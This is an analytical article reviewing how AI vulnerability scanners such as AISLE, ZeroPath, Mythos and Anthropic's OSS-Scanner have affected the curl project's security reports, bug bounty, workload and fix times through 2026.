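Stenberg called some of the findings "truly awesome" and told Elektroniktidningen that their quality overwhelmed him. He credited Rogers as well as the software, describing a good tool in the hands of a competent person as "a powerful combination". He was particularly impressed because curl's other analysers were reporting no problems when Rogers's first list arrived.

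But he also thought that people were making too much of the number of bugs. Most were small, and none of the first 50 was critical. curl's developers normally fix several hundred bugs per release, so another 50 or 100 did not amaze him. By 17 October they had merged well over 300 fixes for the next release, already a record with 19 days left before the release. About 120 of those fixes came from the AI reports.

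Stenberg therefore described the scanners as "more evolution than revolution". He compared them to earlier improvements in finding bugs: compilers with better warnings, then static analysers, then fuzzing in the mid-2010s. Each exposed mistakes developers had not known about, without greatly changing how they worked.

Stenberg also had practical doubts. curl had stopped using some static analysers because its developers could not stop them repeating warnings they had already rejected. He wondered whether preventing such repeats would be even harder with AI, whose results are difficult to reproduce. GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant that can review proposed changes, had mostly disappointed him, and apart from occasional experiments he still used no AI in his own programming. He also thought it an open question whether it was right to use systems that consume so much energy and learn from other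 people's work.

Stenberg still wanted to use the scanners. By mid-October the curl project had its own access to ZeroPath, and he was looking forward to adding one or more AI analysers to the automatic checks that curl runs on new code. He also admitted that he might be "speaking too early" and that the tools could still prove revolutionary.

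## Have Rogers's conclusions held up?

Rogers drew four main conclusions from his work with the scanners in 2025:

- AI scanners would probably be the most influential technology for finding vulnerabilities since about 2013, when a tool called afl-fuzz made fuzzing popular again.
- Their greatest value lay in exposing mismatches between what programmers intended and what their code does.
- They would take over much of the code review that penetration testers do for a living.
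- Nobody had solved the problem of the load that bug reports put on maintainers. The load depended on how the reporter behaved, and scanner companies could help by giving open-source projects free access.

curl is a good place to test these conclusions because its maintainers publish their verdicts on the reports they receive. When Anthropic sent them 45 claimed vulnerabilities in November 2026, for example, Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gave the outcome for all of them.

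Rogers is no longer a neutral judge of these conclusions. He drew them before he joined AISLE, but by May 2026 he was working there, and the company benefits when people believe them. AISLE also publishes many of the relevant figures. Its comparisons with competitors are advertising, but its count of vulnerabilities in curl is reliable because curl's maintainers decide what qualifies.

### The biggest advance since fuzzing?

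By late November 2026, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities in curl for the year. The bug bounty had paid for the same number between 2019 and July 2025. In April he had predicted about 50 for the year, and in May at least 60.

Stenberg (2026), in *A curl audit by Aisle*, credits AISLE with 35 published curl vulnerabilities over about a year, more than any other group or person has ever found. The curl release of 24 June fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities. Six of them were among AISLE's 35, and Rogers had reported all six. AISLE says that the next most successful AI company found three of the 18, and that researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one each.

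Anthropic's Mythos model did much worse. In April Anthropic had said that Mythos was so good at finding security flaws that only selected companies would get it at first. Stenberg (2026) writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that someone with access scanned curl for him and the resulting report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were behaviour that curl's documentation already described, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false positives. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing.

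This is weak evidence against AI scanners in general. AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so many of the easier bugs were gone. Mythos also didn't find all the bugs that were left. The June release fixed the one vulnerability it had found and 17 others, and AISLE says that Stenberg's article about Mythos prompted much of the research behind those 17.

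On 24 August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then scanned the code and had sent 29 reports by the next day. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that curl's security team accepted six of AISLE's findings as vulnerabilities in time for the 2 September release. All six were low severity.

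Fort calls the result "six to zero", but AISLE joined the search only after its rivals had found nothing, and it would have had little reason to publicise a failure. Three weeks later, on 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a worse vulnerability than any of AISLE's six. Tong had used OSS-Scanner, a new Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects.

Stenberg explains how an attack on this flaw would work. A program uses curl to upload a file to a malicious server over HTTP/2. The server interrupts the upload in a way that makes curl end the transfer but keep a reference to the memory that held the transfer's details. The program then frees that memory. As curl shuts down, it downloads data from the server into the same memory and treats it as the old details, which include the address of code to run. The attacker can therefore choose what code curl runs.

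The attack needs an upload of roughly the right size and a particular arrangement of memory, and Stenberg thinks a crash is much more likely than a takeover. He still rated the flaw's severity high and called it one of the worst in curl for a long time. As of May, the most recent flaw with that rating dated from October 2023. curl moved its next release forward two weeks to fix the new flaw, so the flaw was presumably already in the code that AISLE had scanned in August.

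Rogers's general forecast has therefore held up better than anyone's ranking of the products, including his own. ZeroPath, his clear favourite in 2025, had also stopped finding problems in curl by August 2026. Different AI tools kept finding vulnerabilities that others had missed, and together they produced an unprecedented rise in the number found in curl.

Stenberg, who had called the scanners "more evolution than revolution", wrote in May 2026 that they were significantly better at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. He said they found more of the familiar kinds of mistake but had not yet reported a new kind. When he asked other developers on Mastodon in April, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they too were getting more and better reports. The poll was informal, but the replies make it unlikely that curl is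 a special case. Nobody knows yet whether the findings will level off after a few years, as some expect from the history of fuzzing.

### Mismatches between intent and code

Stenberg's list of what sets AI analysers apart begins with their ability to notice when code does not do what its comment says. He also mentioned their knowledge of protocols and third-party libraries, which lets them spot wrong assumptions. Rogers had written something similar eight months earlier.

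Some of the 2026 vulnerabilities are mismatches of this kind. The oldest of Rogers's six from June had been in curl since March 2001. It affects libcurl, the form of curl that programmers build into their own software. libcurl keeps connections open to reuse them. If a program changed the certificate it used to identify itself, libcurl could keep using a connection it had opened with the old certificate. Each step works as written, but the program still acts under its old identity.

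Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe programming language, which prevents most mistakes in handling memory, would have avoided only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities. The other 67 show that AI tools are finding much more than the classic errors of C, though they aren't necessarily all mismatches between intent and code.

The results from OSS-Scanner show how many ordinary bugs turn up in a search for vulnerabilities. A curl maintainer, Max Dymond, had signed the project up at the end of October, and on 5 November Anthropic sent its 45 claimed vulnerabilities. The curl team reached these verdicts:

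| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

In the last of these, curl's behavior was already correct, and the proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability that the report described.

Of the 45 findings, 41 were real defects, although only five were vulnerabilities. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of the findings, compared with about 43% of other vulnerability reports earlier in the year. Part of the difference arose because curl raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities and so classified some borderline cases as ordinary bugs.

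The batch supports Rogers's view that the scanners are good at finding bugs of all kinds. It is less clear that the greatest value lies in these bugs. Stenberg points out that AI tends to find problems that no user has ever run into, which often makes them unimportant. People can combine libcurl's many options in almost unlimited ways, and he complains that AI tools and their users try strange combinations and treat every small discrepancy as a vulnerability. He wrote that if the findings stayed this trivial, curl might reconsider taking part in OSS-Scanner.

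In 2025 Rogers wrote that he would accept more false positives in exchange for more real findings, because even a false alarm can be a sign of fragile code. That is reasonable for someone who chooses to run a scanner and has time to read the results, but much less so for a maintainer whom other people keep sending results.

### Replacing code reviewers

Companies hire penetration testers to find ways into their systems before attackers do. Rogers expected the scanners to replace much of this work and "likely a lot of" the testers. He thought talented people would still have jobs, because the hardest part is knowing what to attack in a whole system and what to do after getting in. He also thought the scanners could already replace human reviewers for less critical code, but saw them as an aid to reviewers for now when the code protects millions of dollars.

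AI now plays some part in nearly all the searching for vulnerabilities in curl. On 22 October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that curl had received hundreds of vulnerability reports in the previous few months and that "every single one had AI involved to some extent". He can generally tell that AI was involved from a report's wording and length, so some people may have found a flaw themselves and used AI only to describe it. But Stenberg also says that writing a program that triggers a vulnerability, which used to be a complicated part of a researcher's work, now takes a prompt or two.

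People still do much of the rest. Stenberg attributes AISLE's success partly to "a team of skilled humans" who back up its findings, and the company's employees have written several dozen changes to curl. The AI tools also remain bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug and at judging severity. curl's team accepted one of the five vulnerabilities listed as confirmed in the Mythos report, and five of OSS-Scanner's 45. Stenberg notes that human reporters are bad at this too, so pentesters can't count on this skill to keep them in work. Deciding whether a flaw matters often requires knowing how people actually use the program, and curl's maintainers know this better than any outsider.

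curl's own code review has become a mixture of the two. Stenberg says that AI reviewers are not good enough to replace human ones, who are much better at keeping a change in line with the rest of the program. Yet when the humans can find nothing more wrong with a complicated change, the AI often still finds a problem or two.

Rogers was right that AI would take over much of the search for flaws in source code. His forecast about jobs is harder to check against curl, because the project gets its reports from outsiders and does not employ pentesters. AI may have put some pentesters out of work or let the same people examine far more code.

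### The end of the bounty

To handle its load of reports, curl first stopped paying for them. Stenberg (2026) gives the bounty's last day as 31 January 2026 in *The curl bug-bounty ends on January 31, 2026*, although AISLE puts the closure in late 2025. The bounty had paid $101,020 for 87 reports by the time it closed.

Rogers approved of curl's decision to end its bug bounties. In Elektroniktidningen's *cURL removes bug bounties*, he said that he would have ended the payments long ago and did not expect curl to lose much by it. He argued that anyone able to find a critical vulnerability in curl could earn far more elsewhere and would do it for the fame. He also said that a report is worth the same to the developers wherever it comes from, but a reward that buys lunch in Sweden can be a large sum in a poor country. Small rewards can therefore attract many people who have little to lose by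 sending a bad report.

Rogers had run Opera's bug bounty for two years, so he knew bounties from both sides. In *My 2025 Bug Bounty Stories*, Rogers (2025) describes using ZeroPath to find a serious flaw in a program that Opera had published for managing access to servers. The flaw let any user into every server the program managed. He reported it through Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounties for others, where an employee closed the report as impossible to reproduce and asked for a video. Rogers thought the employee had never installed the program, which is difficult to set up. He went to the developer, who fixed the flaw. Outside staff who don't know a program can reject a correct report as easily as they can pass on a wrong one, so hiring them is not a simple way to relieve maintainers.

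Reports kept coming after the bounty ended, and by April curl was receiving about twice as many as in 2025. About 15% or 16% of them described real vulnerabilities, up from about 5% the year before, and the slop had practically disappeared by spring. Rogers was right that good researchers would keep reporting without the money. It is less certain that ending the payments got rid of the slop, because the AI models were improving at the same time.

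### Too many good reports

In a post that Willison copied to his blog in April, Stenberg said that the "AI slop tsunami" had turned into a "plain security report tsunami". By late May more than one report was arriving per day, and the reports were long, detailed and mostly worth reading. He was spending almost all his time on them and was worried about his colleagues. For the first time in his life, his wife was concerned about his working hours.

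Rogers had argued that the load on maintainers depends on the reporter, and that was true of his own reports in 2025. Stenberg now similarly advises reporters to ask the project how it wants to receive several findings, to supply a program that shows the problem and, if possible, a fix, and to stay available for questions. He also asks that a human write a short first paragraph, because AI-written reports run to hundreds of lines and repeat themselves.

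But good manners can't solve the whole problem, because no single reporter can do much about how many reports the others send. A hundred considerate people can still send more than seven maintainers can handle, and they often report the same flaw because many of them use similar models. As soon as curl publishes a fix, other researchers have their AI tools search it for omissions and similar mistakes.

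curl responded with a series of changes:

- It accepted no vulnerability reports at all from 1 July to 3 August, so that the maintainers could rest.
- From 26 October it asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity openly on GitHub. Only more serious ones stay private.
- It gradually raised its standard for low-severity vulnerabilities and now treats more of the far-fetched ones as ordinary bugs.

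Open handling lets anyone help assess a report or write a fix, but also gives attackers more time to use a flaw before users have the corrected version. Stenberg accepts this risk for minor flaws because he sees no other way to cope. More than 90% of the reports in recent years could quickly be recognised as below high severity, so the change covers most of the work.

curl can't simply ignore minor vulnerabilities, because a reporter can appeal to MITRE, the organisation that oversees CVEs. One reporter did so in February over a bug that required an illegal host name and a privileged attacker on the victim's own machine or network. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times before it agreed in June that the bug did not need a CVE.

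Companies have meanwhile done much of what Rogers asked. curl has used AISLE's product since February 2026 and has also received results from ZeroPath, Codex Security, Mythos and OSS-Scanner. This helps the maintainers find flaws before attackers do, but each new scanner also gives them more reports to read. Eleven of the bugs from OSS-Scanner were still waiting when Stenberg wrote about them. He wants the companies that depend on curl to give the project money to pay more developers. Squid's volunteers also lacked such funding when Rogers sent them his 55 vulnerabilities in 2021.

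### The speed of repair

By May 2026 Rogers was also putting more weight on fixing vulnerabilities. *GitHub Got Hacked. The AI Security Arms Race is Here* (Rogers, 2026) responded to the theft of GitHub's internal code by a group called TeamPCP. Rogers expected criminals to search the stolen code with AI. He argued that finding vulnerabilities is "just a prelude" and that the time needed to fix them matters most, since attackers can now exploit some critical flaws within hours of publication.

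He wrote the article for AISLE, which sells a service for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and the article ends with an invitation to contact the company. It says AISLE's customers see fewer than 5% false positives and take four days on average to fix a flaw. It does not explain how the figures were measured or which flaws they cover, so they are weak evidence.

The argument is sound, and Stenberg had made a similar one in April with nothing to sell. For example, curl's team took only hours to confirm the high-severity flaw that Tong found, but the corrected version came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, even though curl had hurried. Users then had to install it, and many of them have curl inside products that only the manufacturer can update. Writing fixes faster would shorten only part of this delay.

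The article also departs from Rogers's 2025 advice that security teams should not apply the scanners' fixes. He now wrote that AI systems excel at repair. In between, he had published several complaints about AI-written code. *LLM Feed* (Rogers, 2026), an index of his blog up to March, lists three articles about AI slop from the previous winter, including one on his efforts to rescue a security tool called Gixy from poor AI-generated changes.

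His new employer is an obvious reason for the change of tone, but the tools may also have improved. AISLE says its software generated the fixes for three of the six vulnerabilities Rogers reported in June. Stenberg had more mixed results with OSS-Scanner in November. A few of its proposed fixes were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through the long report and write the fix by hand.
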